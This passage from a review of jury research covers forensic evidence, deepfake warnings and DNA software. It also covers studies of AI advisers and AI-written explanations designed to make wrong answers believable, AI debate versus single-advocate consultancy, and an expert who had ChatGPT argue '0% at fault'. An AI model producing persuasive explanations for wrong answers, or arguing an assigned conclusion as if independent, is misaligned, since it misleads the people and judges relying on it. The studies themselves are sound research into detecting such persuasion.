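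Other experiments had better results. In *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020), 1,420 participants read testimony about a fingerprint or a bitemark from an examiner who had done well or badly in blind proficiency tests, in which a laboratory slips test samples into an examiner's ordinary work. When the examiner had done badly, cross-examination significantly reduced both guilty votes and ratings of the examiner. *Mock Juror Perceptions of Forensics* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) reports that knowing about such tests did not prejudice jurors, which matters to laboratories that worry about how defence lawyers might use the scores.

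In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI adviser, and then answered again. The adviser always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people could not tell an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong. Jurors get no such feedback on an expert, and the closest substitute a lawyer can offer them is the expert's test scores.

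*Individual versus group decision making* reports an experiment that comes closer to the test of sensitivity. Its mock jurors heard opposing experts, one of whom relied on a much better study than the other. Cross-examination that exposed the weaker study's flaws made jurors more likely to side with the better science. Part of the benefit came through deliberation, which was more productive when jurors had specific flaws to discuss. The researchers suggest that earlier experiments found cross-examination useless because their participants decided alone.

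This might also explain the firearms result, since those participants read a synopsis and never talked to each other. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Crozier and colleagues also recruited their participants online and still found an effect. In their experiment the lawyer could point to a bad test record, and in the one on opposing experts the lawyer could point to a badly designed study. A lawyer who can get the witness to admit only that firearms comparison is fallible probably has much less to work with.

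For software, this means the defence needs material about the program before cross-examination starts. A lawyer with validation results showing that a DNA program does poorly on four-person mixtures can ask the expert about that weakness. If the vendor has kept those results secret, she can only ask whether the program ever makes mistakes, and he will say that every program does.

### Opposing experts

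Calling a defence expert has better support than questioning the prosecution's. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 jury-eligible adults a mock trial with fingerprint evidence. Some participants heard no fingerprint evidence and some heard the prosecution's expert unanswered. The rest also heard one of three defence experts:

| Defence expert's testimony | What it disputes |
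|---|---|
| Fingerprint comparison carries a general risk of error | The method |
| The print from this crime scene was not good enough to compare | This use of the method |
| The print did not come from the defendant | The conclusion |

Mitchell and Garrett found that all three experts significantly changed how participants saw the prosecution's evidence, and that the two who had examined the print had a larger effect than the one who spoke about the method. In a comment published by CSAFE, Mitchell said that challenging jurors' belief that forensics is nearly infallible can work much better than limiting the wording of the prosecution's expert, and the firearms experiments support his claim.

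The effect of the defence expert's rebuttal depended on whether participants had earlier said they worried more about convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. Lawyers who can question potential jurors before trial therefore have a reason to ask about this, and the same rebuttal may work on some juries but not others.

The effect extends to firearms evidence. In Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, most participants would convict when a firearms examiner's testimony went unanswered. Guilty verdicts fell significantly when the defence called either another examiner who reached a different conclusion or a research scientist who explained the limits of the discipline. Participants also thought it less likely that the defendant had fired the gun, and rated firearms examination in general as less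 reliable. The effects differed by type of defence expert.

None of this shows that opposing experts make verdicts more accurate. Fingerprint examiners are usually right, and an expert who testifies about the general risk of error can say the same thing whether or not the print is the defendant's. Suppose the defence could find someone to dispute 90% of correct identifications and all of the wrong ones. A dispute would then only slightly reduce the chance that an identification was correct, and a jury that treated the two experts as cancelling each other out would acquit many guilty people. A "draw" is the right result when the prosecution's evidence is worth little, but the participants had no way of knowing whether it was.

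An expert who says the print was too smudged to compare gives jurors more to judge, because he makes a claim about one particular print. If the print is clear, the prosecution can show it on a screen. Software experts are often in a worse position, since nobody can see on a screen that a program has miscounted the contributors to a DNA mixture. The defence expert needs to run the program himself with a different assumption and show that the answer changes.

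### Instructions about error rates

A judge can also tell jurors how often a method goes wrong. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, tested this on 897 people who read about a convenience store robbery. The only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was either a fingerprint or a voice recording. The expert either declared an identification or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge gave either generic instructions or instructions that included error rates. About 110 people read each of the eight versions.

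The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprint evidence as with voice evidence. If 20% of jurors would convict on the voice evidence, for instance, about 64% would convict on the fingerprint. According to CSAFE's summary of the same title, jurors may distrust a new technique even if it is more reliable than the old one. This is another reason to doubt that jurors are in awe of forensic technology in general. They seem to rely on what they already believe about each kind of evidence, and most people grew up with stories in which fingerprints are never wrong.

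The instruction about error rates reduced guilty verdicts when the expert declared a fingerprint identification but made no difference when the expert gave a likelihood ratio. As with DNA, the expert's ratio often leaves out mistakes by the examiner, though jurors may think it already accounts for the uncertainty. Jurors who heard both the ratio and the error rate therefore had as much reason to lower their estimate as those who heard a flat identification.

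The instruction probably had little excess trust to correct in the voice comparison. CSAFE concludes that error rates matter most for evidence that people already assume to be highly reliable. The instruction did nearly what a good one should, since it lowered trust where trust was highest. But the experiment did not compare low and high error rates, a difference that should matter to jurors. Participants who thought it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one convicted less often, and those with the opposite concern convicted more often, in line with the results on opposing experts.

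### Warnings about fake videos

Sometimes the right instruction is to ignore the evidence altogether. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026, *Communications Psychology*) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, that tested whether people can do this with a *deepfake*. A deepfake is a realistic video made with AI in which someone appears to do or say something that they did not.

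In the first two experiments, participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some people saw a real recording of an actor, and some saw a fake in which software had swapped the actor's face. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Before the video, some participants read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake", and others read only that deepfakes exist. Participants then rated Carter's guilt and explained their answers. The second experiment had all the versions, with 34 to 48 people in each. These are the shares who thought Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason:

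| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Control, words drowned out | 10.4% | – | – |

The specific warning cut the influence of the fake nearly in half, but almost half of those who read it still relied on the confession. The figure in the first experiment was similar, at 53.3%. In the third, a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, and the share of people who relied on the confession fell from 87.5% without a warning to 56.0% with one.

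Many participants who relied on the fake video had believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning said that the video was a deepfake, but 53.8% of those 52 still used its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. The corresponding shares were 44.7% in the second experiment and 50.0% in the third. The shares in the first two experiments compare with about 10% to 12% in the control groups.

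Carter is a fictional man in a fictional scenario, and the video of him is fake within that fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out that participants lost track of these layers and answered as they would about a film character, who can be guilty even though the film is invented. Participants' written explanations gave no sign of such confusion, however. The way belief in the warning was measured also complicates the results. People who answered "maybe yes" to whether the video was fake apparently counted as believing the warning, and someone who thinks a confession may be genuine has some reason to hold it against the man who made it.

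In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used a setting closer to a criminal case. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read statements about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a fake video in which a woman said she had seen a local politician driving the car. The warning said the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was therefore likely to be false. It again reduced, but did not eliminate, the video's influence on judgements of the politician's guilt.

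In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with old convictions for fraud. Discrediting her lowered the ratings of guilt, but the warning had a larger effect when she was introduced as a doctor, perhaps because the fraudster had less credibility to lose. Together, the warning and the discrediting introduction removed only about half of the effect that the video had on viewers who heard her introduced as a doctor and received no warning.

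Some remaining influence is reasonable because the warning used the word "likely". Suppose a viewer thinks there is one chance in four that the warning is mistaken, and would be 80% sure of the politician's guilt if the witness were real. She should then be at least 20% sure. The control group had read nothing that accused him, so an ideal juror would also have ended up more sure of his guilt than that group. Spearing and colleagues favour a different explanation. They think rejecting the video leaves a gap in the story, because somebody drove the car and the case file offered no other suspect. If they are right, a defence lawyer who attacks a fake video should also say who else might have done it.

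In court, a judge would normally exclude a video that everybody agrees is fake, so jurors are more likely to see one whose authenticity the parties dispute. The second row of the table is more relevant to that situation. Telling people that the real video was a deepfake lowered the share who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%, which gives a guilty defendant a reason to claim falsely that a real video is fake. Even the general warning significantly lowered ratings of guilt after the real video, though it did not make people significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason. A judge who told every jury that videos can be fake would make jurors more sceptical and might not help them spot the fakes.

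### Explanations that keep trust in a wrong answer

A party with a wrong result can try to explain it convincingly instead of hiding it. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied how far such explanations keep people's trust. The 205 participants, from a US university and an online work platform, each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had explanations designed to make them believable. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

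They usually based it on the explanation, in about 65% of cases, and there the average ratings were almost identical for wrong and right answers:

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| All easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| All questions on biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
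| All questions on business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| All questions on mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| All questions on social science and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

The main result, the near-equality in the first row, covers only the answers for which people relied on the explanation. Participants trusted wrong answers much less when they used their own knowledge or when the question was easy. On legal and social questions, the gap between right and wrong answers was more than a point. On difficult questions, and in medicine and business, participants rated wrong answers slightly higher than right ones. A juror listening to evidence about DNA or the cause of a death is probably in the same position as participants who faced those questions.

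The gap in trust between right and wrong answers also varied with education and age. People with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers nearly 0.6 points less than right ones, while those with less formal education trusted them only about 0.2 points less. The gap was about 0.1 points for people aged 18 to 24 and over a point for the small group aged 65 or more. Juries usually include people of different ages and education levels, so one juror may doubt an explanation that the others accept, but Fan and colleagues did not let participants talk to each other.

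The experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added, because nobody saw an answer without one. Participants also rated their trust without having to act on it. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, yet the average rating fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. People who discovered several bad answers in a row did become more suspicious.

Fan and colleagues propose, but did not test, defences such as checking every citation and number in an explanation and showing the reader which ones passed. In a trial, the natural defence is an opponent who knows the subject, but their participants had no one in that role.

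### Two AI advocates before a lay judge

Computer scientists have studied what happens when a partisan advocate faces an opponent. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles a trial in which only one side can afford an expert.

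Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the advocates could read. The advocates could quote from the stories. Software marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judges knew to trust only those. Debates lasted three rounds. Unaided judges, who had only the question and two possible answers, were right 60% of the time, compared with 78% for judges who heard a single advocate and 88% for those who heard a debate.

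Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were, with other AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but a more persuasive advocate arguing alone made them less accurate. If this holds for people, the harm a skilled expert can do depends largely on whether someone equally skilled answers him.

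Later experiments chose questions on which people already had opinions, and the gains were smaller. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. This is how often people chose the right one of two answers:

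| Experiment | One advocate: before | One advocate: after | Debate: before | Debate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate improved accuracy in all three, while a single advocate helped only with the stories. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, 74.7% of judges who started with the wrong answer ended up right when a single advocate argued for the right one. But 50.7% of judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the advocate argued for the wrong one. A lone advocate was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to change a judge's mind when arguing for the right answer as when arguing for the wrong one (the likelihood ratio). Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of sessions with one advocate turned a right answer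 into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. The sceptics also did a little better with debate, but that difference could be due to chance.

The newest result, from Carro and colleagues, warrants caution. Participants who read a debate started well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than those who heard one advocate. Their final accuracy was only 57.6%, about 9 points higher than the other group's, and with groups of 80 to 90 people that difference could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

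Some of the difference between 88% and 58% probably comes from what the judges could verify. The marked quotations gave Khan's judges passages from the story that they could rely on, much as an exhibit does in court. Carro's debaters had at most 100 words per turn, and readers had to decide which of two confident accounts sounded right. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the AI models, the questions and the judges. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the best 21, by criteria that did not depend on how often they were right, which is not how courts select jurors.

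Carro and colleagues also had some participants discuss the debate in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking about it. Combining people's separate votes, with more weight for the more confident, gave 65.3%. By contrast, deliberation helped mock jurors make use of cross-examination, but those jurors had specific flaws in a study to discuss, and a short online chat differs from a day of jury deliberation. Participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was some guide to accuracy in these experiments.

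AI debates are also fairer than most trials. In the experiments by Khan, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues, both sides had equal time and equal access to the sources, and the judges knew that one of the two answers was right. In the experiments with human judges, the two sides also had equal skill, because both debaters were copies of one model. A defendant facing a software company's expert may have a lawyer who has never seen the program, and the jury may have to decide whether the result supports any conclusion. The figures for a single advocate may apply to that trial better than the figures for debate.

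### Safeguards that separate good evidence from bad

Of the safeguards of a trial, an opponent with equal access to the evidence has the best support. Defence experts lowered the weight jurors gave to fingerprint and firearms evidence. In the debate experiments, where the researchers knew the right answer, people usually reached it more often with two opposing advocates than with one. But no one has run a mock trial in which the prosecution's evidence is sometimes sound and sometimes not, and a defence expert attacks it in both cases. So nobody knows how much of the defence expert's effect is sensitivity to the quality of the evidence and how much is general scepticism.

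The evidence supports cross-examination when the lawyer can point to something specific, such as failed proficiency tests or a flaw in a study, and it may also need jurors to deliberate afterward. Without these conditions, the best-powered tests found little or no effect. Instructions about error rates helped in one experiment, where participants read the case and decided alone, when the examiner made an unqualified identification using a type of evidence jurors already trust. Warnings about a fake recording reduce its influence by at most about half, and they also reduce belief in genuine recordings. Changing the examiner's wording has the least support, except when the examiner uses the most limited phrase.

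The more successful safeguards demand more from the defence. A judge can change an examiner's wording for free, but an opposing expert needs a fee, time and access to the software. If a vendor protects its trade secret by refusing to let the defence test the software, the jury therefore hears only one side's argument about the software.

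## Surveys, interviews and records of real trials

The participants in all these experiments judged staged cases. To study verdicts that have consequences, researchers question jurors, lawyers and experts after the trial, or reconstruct cases from court records. Researchers can't control the evidence in these studies, since no judge would let them assign defence experts at random.

### Jurors in 26 Texas commitment trials

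Marcus Boccaccini, Daniel Murrie and colleagues surveyed 299 jurors at the end of 26 civil commitment trials of sexual offenders in Texas. The psychologist Franklin (2013) summarises the study in *Texas SVP jurors ignoring actuarial risk scores* (SVP means "sexually violent predator"). Each man had been scored on at least the Static-99 and the MnSOST-R, which are checklists for sexual reoffending, and the PCL-R, which rates psychopathy.

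The researchers could not compare the scores with the verdicts, because 25 of the 26 juries voted for confinement and the other could not agree. (A second jury later confined that man too.) Instead, they used jurors' ratings of how likely the man was to commit another sexual offence within a year of release and how hard the decision had been. They found no evidence that either rating varied with the scores.

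The study's 299 jurors served in only 26 trials, each about one man, so the researchers had only 26 sets of scores to compare. With 26 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, and a real but moderate link could easily miss that threshold. Scores also influence which men prosecutors bring to trial, so most of these men probably had high scores. If their scores were similar, any effect on jurors would be hard to detect.

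Most jurors thought the man likely to reoffend within a year, which is better evidence that the scores carried little weight. The instrument's tables don't support that belief, since even men who score 8 have a five-year reoffense rate of only about a third. The state's experts may have told the jurors that he was likely to reoffend that soon, but in that case the jurors preferred the experts' opinions to the scores, as many mock jurors did.

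Boccaccini and colleagues suggest that the exact figures didn't matter to people who considered any risk enough. In an earlier survey of Texas jurors, more than half said that even a 1% chance of reoffending made a sexual offender dangerous, and the state's courts had not defined "likely". This explanation fits the verdicts better than the ratings. A juror who would confine a man with a 1% risk can still distinguish a 10% risk from a 40% risk, although she has less reason to do so.

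Whether the defence called a witness, especially an expert, did make a difference. The state had two experts in almost all the trials, while the defence had at least one in only seven. In those seven, jurors rated the man's risk lower and were more sceptical that experts can predict reoffending. The mock trials with fingerprint and firearms evidence, in which researchers assigned the defence expert at random, had similar results.

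In the Texas trials, the seven men who had experts may have been safer than the others, because defence lawyers often struggle to find an expert willing to testify for a man who really is dangerous. The researchers raise this possibility themselves. If it is the whole explanation, jurors must have recognised the safer men by something other than their scores, such as the details of their crimes, because the jurors' ratings did not follow the scores. Testing this would require pairs of men with similar records, only one of whom had an expert. The survey can't settle the question because 26 trials are too few to provide enough such pairs.

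Other places may differ too. All such Texas trials took place in Montgomery County, and by 2013 only one jury in the state had voted unanimously against confinement.

Real jurors seem to approve of actuarial instruments in principle. *‘He seems odd’* cites a later survey by Boccaccini and others in which people who had served on commitment juries thought evaluators who used an actuarial instrument were more accurate than those who relied on clinical judgement alone. It also notes that jurors in a trial hear the score from a witness, so researchers studying the trial can't separate the weight jurors give the score from the weight they give the witness.

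### Experts and the side that hires them

The workbook for the Static-99R lets an expert describe the same man with quite different percentages. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, asked 109 evaluators which figures they report. Most gave at least one recidivism rate from a comparison group, and beyond that they agreed on little. Their choices followed the side they usually worked for:

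| | Usually worked for the defence | Usually worked for the prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | ordinary released offenders | high-risk, high-need offenders |
| Period | 5 years | 10 years |
| Uncertainty | more likely to report confidence intervals and the instrument's accuracy | less likely to |

State agency evaluators reported more like the prosecution's evaluators did, but they were more likely than the others to say that choosing a comparison group was at least somewhat difficult.

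Each side's figures are correct for the group they describe. The formal arguments about explanations did not establish whether experts look for convenient true statements, but these evaluators usually seem to.

The survey cannot show whether working for prosecutors gradually persuades evaluators that the high-risk table is the right one, or whether prosecutors hire evaluators who already think so. A defence lawyer would likewise look for someone who always reports confidence intervals. Evaluators could be sincere in either case. The difference hardly matters to a jury, which hears the slanted figure either way, but it matters to a court that wants to fix the problem. The court could appoint neutral evaluators if the work changes their views, but it would have to prescribe the figures that everyone reports if lawyers select evaluators for the views they already hold.

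The Texas results suggest that the slant in the figures may have had little effect on the verdicts, because the jurors' ratings didn't follow the scores. A label such as "high risk" may have had more effect, since labels influenced people more than rates did in the experiments on how to word a score.

### What public defenders see

Lawyers watch many more juries than researchers do. Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 17 people in American public defence between December 2022 and August 2023 for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*. Thirteen were public defenders, and the others were scientists, technologists and a specialist in technology law. The interviews covered software that the government uses against defendants, mainly probabilistic genotyping and facial recognition.

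Several participants said that judges admit the results of DNA software because they regard it as ordinary DNA evidence. Ordinary analysis of a good sample from one person is about as reliable as any forensic method, but scientists still disagree about how well the software handles complex mixtures. Participants thought jurors make the same mistake. One said people reason that "a machine doesn't have feelings" and therefore makes reliable decisions. Another said that a likelihood ratio of 800 octillion, which is 8 followed by 29 zeros, sounds like certainty to a juror.

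This conflicts with the experiments, where people who heard a ratio of a million often changed their odds by a factor of less than 10. The size of the numbers may explain part of the difference, as few experimenters have tried numbers with 29 zeros. In the trials the defenders described, other evidence also often pointed to their client, so a conviction does not show that the number persuaded the jury. The researchers found the participants through a defenders' mailing list and personal contacts, and interviewed no judges, jurors, prosecutors or laboratory staff. They warn against assuming that the answers represent the views of defenders throughout the country.

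The interviews are more valuable on how the evidence reaches a jury or fails to, which the lawyers know at first hand. Several participants described cases in which the prosecutor or the company withdrew the software's result when the defence was about to get access to the software or a hearing on its reliability. In other cases the prosecutor offered a plea deal too good to refuse. These outcomes helped the client, but they also mean that juries rarely see the software evidence that the defence was best placed to attack. A researcher who collected only trial verdicts would miss these cases and might conclude that juries almost never reject such evidence.

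Some deference happens before trial. Two participants said that a defence lawyer may see "DNA" in a report, assume that the case is hopeless and advise a guilty plea without looking into the software. Others had not realised that the laboratory had used software, because the only sign of it in the report was the form of the statistic. Even careful writers can get that form wrong. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* includes a sample sentence, apparently meant to be incriminating, in which the evidence is 5 billion times more likely if the DNA came from three strangers than if it came from the defendant and two strangers. As printed, that result strongly favours the defendant.

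Jurors may not hear that police used facial recognition. Participants described police running a photograph through the program, choosing one of the faces it returns, and including that person's photograph in a set of six shown to a witness. If the witness picks that person, the prosecution presents the witness's identification and calls the search a mere lead. Most courts have refused to hold a hearing on the program's reliability in such cases because nobody offers its output as evidence.

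The search still weakens her identification as evidence. In an invented example, a witness who sees the real culprit among six photographs picks him 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect who doesn't especially resemble him 5% of the time, so her choice has a likelihood ratio of 12. But a program that has searched a million faces will return an innocent man only if he looks very much like the culprit, and she might pick such a man 30% of the time. The ratio then falls to 2. A juror who doesn't know about the search has no reason to discount the identification, and no study of how jurors weigh algorithmic evidence would include the case.

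### What forensic scientists expect of jurors

Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, interviewed fifteen people in autumn 2021: three each of laboratory managers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and academics. They invited 22 people already active in forensic policy and stopped recruiting when each group had three. They asked whether examiners should report probabilities or flat conclusions, whether anyone should trust a program without seeing its source code, and who should regulate such programs. Some people in the field think algorithms would make forensic comparison more rigorous, while others think their opacity would prevent defendants from challenging the evidence against them.

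Fifteen well-informed people can show what someone in each job worries about, but not how many of their colleagues agree. None of them took part as a juror, so their statements about juries are professionals' predictions.

Swofford and Champod describe an earlier survey of fingerprint examiners, whose most common objections to reporting probabilities were that defence lawyers would use them to create reasonable doubt and that jurors might not understand them. About a third of the examiners who still gave flat conclusions seemed open to changing. Experiments support the concern about understanding, since hardly any mock jurors used a likelihood ratio as the expert intended. But the concern about reasonable doubt is a poor reason for an examiner to withhold uncertainty, because deciding whether a doubt is reasonable is the jury's job. When examiners withhold probabilities for either reason,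 their predictions about jurors go untested.

The US Army's criminal investigation laboratory dropped the word "identification" from its reports in 2015, and in 2017 it began using a program called FRStat to support its fingerprint comparisons with statistics. Because the dates of these changes are known, researchers could compare verdicts before and after them, though military cases differ from those that civilian juries decide.

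### Do people treat AI output as factual?

The claim that jurors treat AI outputs as factual comes from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American organisation that supports state court systems. In Runyon's article, Jawwaad Johnson, director of the NCSC's Center for Jury Studies, says "we know" that people often treat AI output as factual, and that this "inflates credibility across the board". The article cites no study for this.

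An NCSC paper on deepfakes (2024) cites a 2021 study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the University of Amsterdam, which found that people could not reliably detect deepfakes and tended to take them for authentic. People fooled by a deepfake don't know that they are looking at the work of an AI, so their mistake shows that they trust video. It doesn't show how they would treat a result that a witness openly attributed to a machine.

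The paper also repeats a claim from a law journal that jurors who get video along with oral testimony are 650% more likely to retain the information. Taken literally, this makes them 7.5 times as likely, so at most about 13% of jurors who hear only oral testimony could retain it, which is hard to believe.

Opinion polls seem to contradict Johnson, but they may not show how jurors would treat algorithmic evidence. In a June 2026 poll for The Center Square, an American news service, 57% of voters said they trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. The poll asked about news, and a person who wouldn't trust a chatbot on an election may still believe a program that compares fingerprints. It also measured attitudes, which the Japanese sentencing experiments suggested can differ from decisions.

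The experiments that measured decisions give Johnson limited support, whether the machine's conclusion was a bullet match, an assessment of guilt or an answer to an examination question. The NCSC's statement may describe the way many people use chatbots at home, but as a general claim about jurors it is currently based on professional impressions.

A jury instruction based on it could also do harm. Maura Grossman, a lawyer and research professor who spoke alongside Johnson, warned that emphasizing fakery too much would make jurors doubt legitimate evidence, and experiments on deepfake warnings support her concern.

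### One DNA sample and two programs

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a federal drug case in which a jury would have had to weigh very different results from two rival programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, that analysed the same faint mixture of DNA from a plastic bag. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population's statistics it used.

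Both results favoured the defendant. The evidence was 24 times more probable by one result, and over a million times by the other, if he had *not* contributed to the mixture than if he had. According to Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023), in *Commentary on*, a letter from TrueAllele's side, the defendant had requested the testing. The prosecution, advised by Thompson, asked for a *Daubert* hearing to exclude the DNA evidence, reversing the usual roles. The judge never ruled. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence and offered a deal on the rest. The court accepted the defendant's plea in March 2023, so no jury saw either number.

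If there had been a jury, the difference could have mattered. A juror who thought, from the other evidence, that the odds were 10 to 1 that his DNA was on the bag should have lowered her estimate to about 29% after hearing the figure of 24. After hearing 1.2 million, she should have lowered it to about 1 in 120,000. Neither figure would have established whether he had possessed the drugs, since a person can handle a bag without leaving a usable trace. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), who argue STRmix's side, note in their reply, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, that there were also doubts about how the bag had been stored and handled.

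Most of the gap comes from a setting that few jurors would think to ask about. The laboratory's instrument shows each marker as a peak, and the more DNA there is, the higher the peak. Very low peaks may be real DNA or noise, so the laboratory ignores those below a threshold, here 40 units. That left STRmix with 24 peaks. TrueAllele models the noise and needs no such threshold, so it used 210 peaks. Both software camps reran STRmix with other settings, and all of these figures are for the same bag:

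| Program | Lowest peak counted | Assumed contributors | Ratio in favour of his *not* being a contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix | 90 | 2 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, as reported in the case | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| STRmix | 25 | 2 | about 125,000 |
| STRmix | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| STRmix | 20 | 2 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix | 10 | 2 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| TrueAllele, as reported in the case | no fixed threshold | 2 | 1.2 to 16.7 million |

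Lowering the threshold from 40 to 25 multiplied the ratio by about 5,000. Assuming a third contributor then reduced it almost to its original value, though Kalafut and colleagues saw nothing in the data to suggest a third person. Perlin and colleagues say their own runs show that more data yields more information. The ratio did rise overall as the threshold fell, but it dropped by a factor of six between thresholds of 20 and 10.

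Thompson concluded that the results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". He recommended that analysts rerun faint samples at several thresholds and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagree. They argue that the laboratory sets its threshold when it validates the equipment, and that an analyst who reruns a case gets a list of ratios with no way to tell which is best. Worse, he may be tempted to choose the ratio he likes. They borrow a comparison with two weather forecasters who disagree. Knowing that the forecasters disagree doesn't improve the forecast, and one would need each forecaster's past record to do that.

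They are right that reruns can't identify the correct ratio, but reruns can still help a juror. If she hears only "24", she will probably take it for a measurement. If she also hears that a defensible change of threshold raises it to 125,000, she knows that the size of the number depends heavily on a laboratory policy, although every setting in the table favors the same side. Requiring analysts to disclose every run would reduce the temptation to pick the one that gives the preferred result. All three parties agree that it is useful to test the programs on samples whose contributors are known.

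The programs' ratios come with a margin of uncertainty, and laboratories commonly report the lower end, a cautious habit formed in cases where the ratio incriminates the defendant. When the ratio favours the defendant, the lower end is the strongest claim in his favour. The analyst in this case still reported only the lower end, and STRmix did not offer its users the upper end. Kalafut and colleagues are considering whether to add it.

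No one arguing about this case was disinterested, since two of the three letters and articles come from people connected with the programs and Thompson had advised the prosecution. They agree most fully that both programs supported exclusion here. The programs do not always agree. In *New York v. Hillary*, a prosecution that turned partly on scrapings from under a victim's fingernails, STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000. Kalafut and colleagues quote an email in which Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, wrote that his program had found no statistical support for a match. A jury that heard both results would have had to decide whether the DNA evidence pointed to the defendant at all.

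### "0% at fault"

In the Texas litigation over the Watson Grinding explosion, jurors learned how an expert had used an AI to help him or her. In January 2020, gas leaked from a hose at a Houston factory and exploded, killing three people and damaging or destroying many homes. People affected by the blast sued 3M, alleging among other things that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M blamed the factory's owner.

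Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* gives the fullest account of a case in which 3M hired an engineer to write an independent report. He earned $90,000, at $475 an hour, for the 30-page report. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers then found a five-page document that seemed to be written by an AI. The lawyers paused the engineer's deposition, the questioning under oath that precedes a trial, for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages. He had asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". He had also uploaded photographs of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

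The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the 3M expert's report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, which draws on court transcripts and the logs, more cautiously describes the share as "significant portions". 3M tried to disqualify its own expert, but the plaintiffs called him to testify.

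A language model instructed to show that 3M is 0% at fault will produce much the same report whether or not 3M was blameless, so the report's conclusion is almost no evidence about fault (its likelihood ratio is about 1). The prompt by itself is consistent with an engineer forming his own opinion first and using ChatGPT only to write it up, but the question about the photographs is harder to explain this way. The individual arguments in the report could still be sound, as they could in a lawyer's brief, but jurors would have to check each one themselves instead of relying on the judgement of an independent expert.

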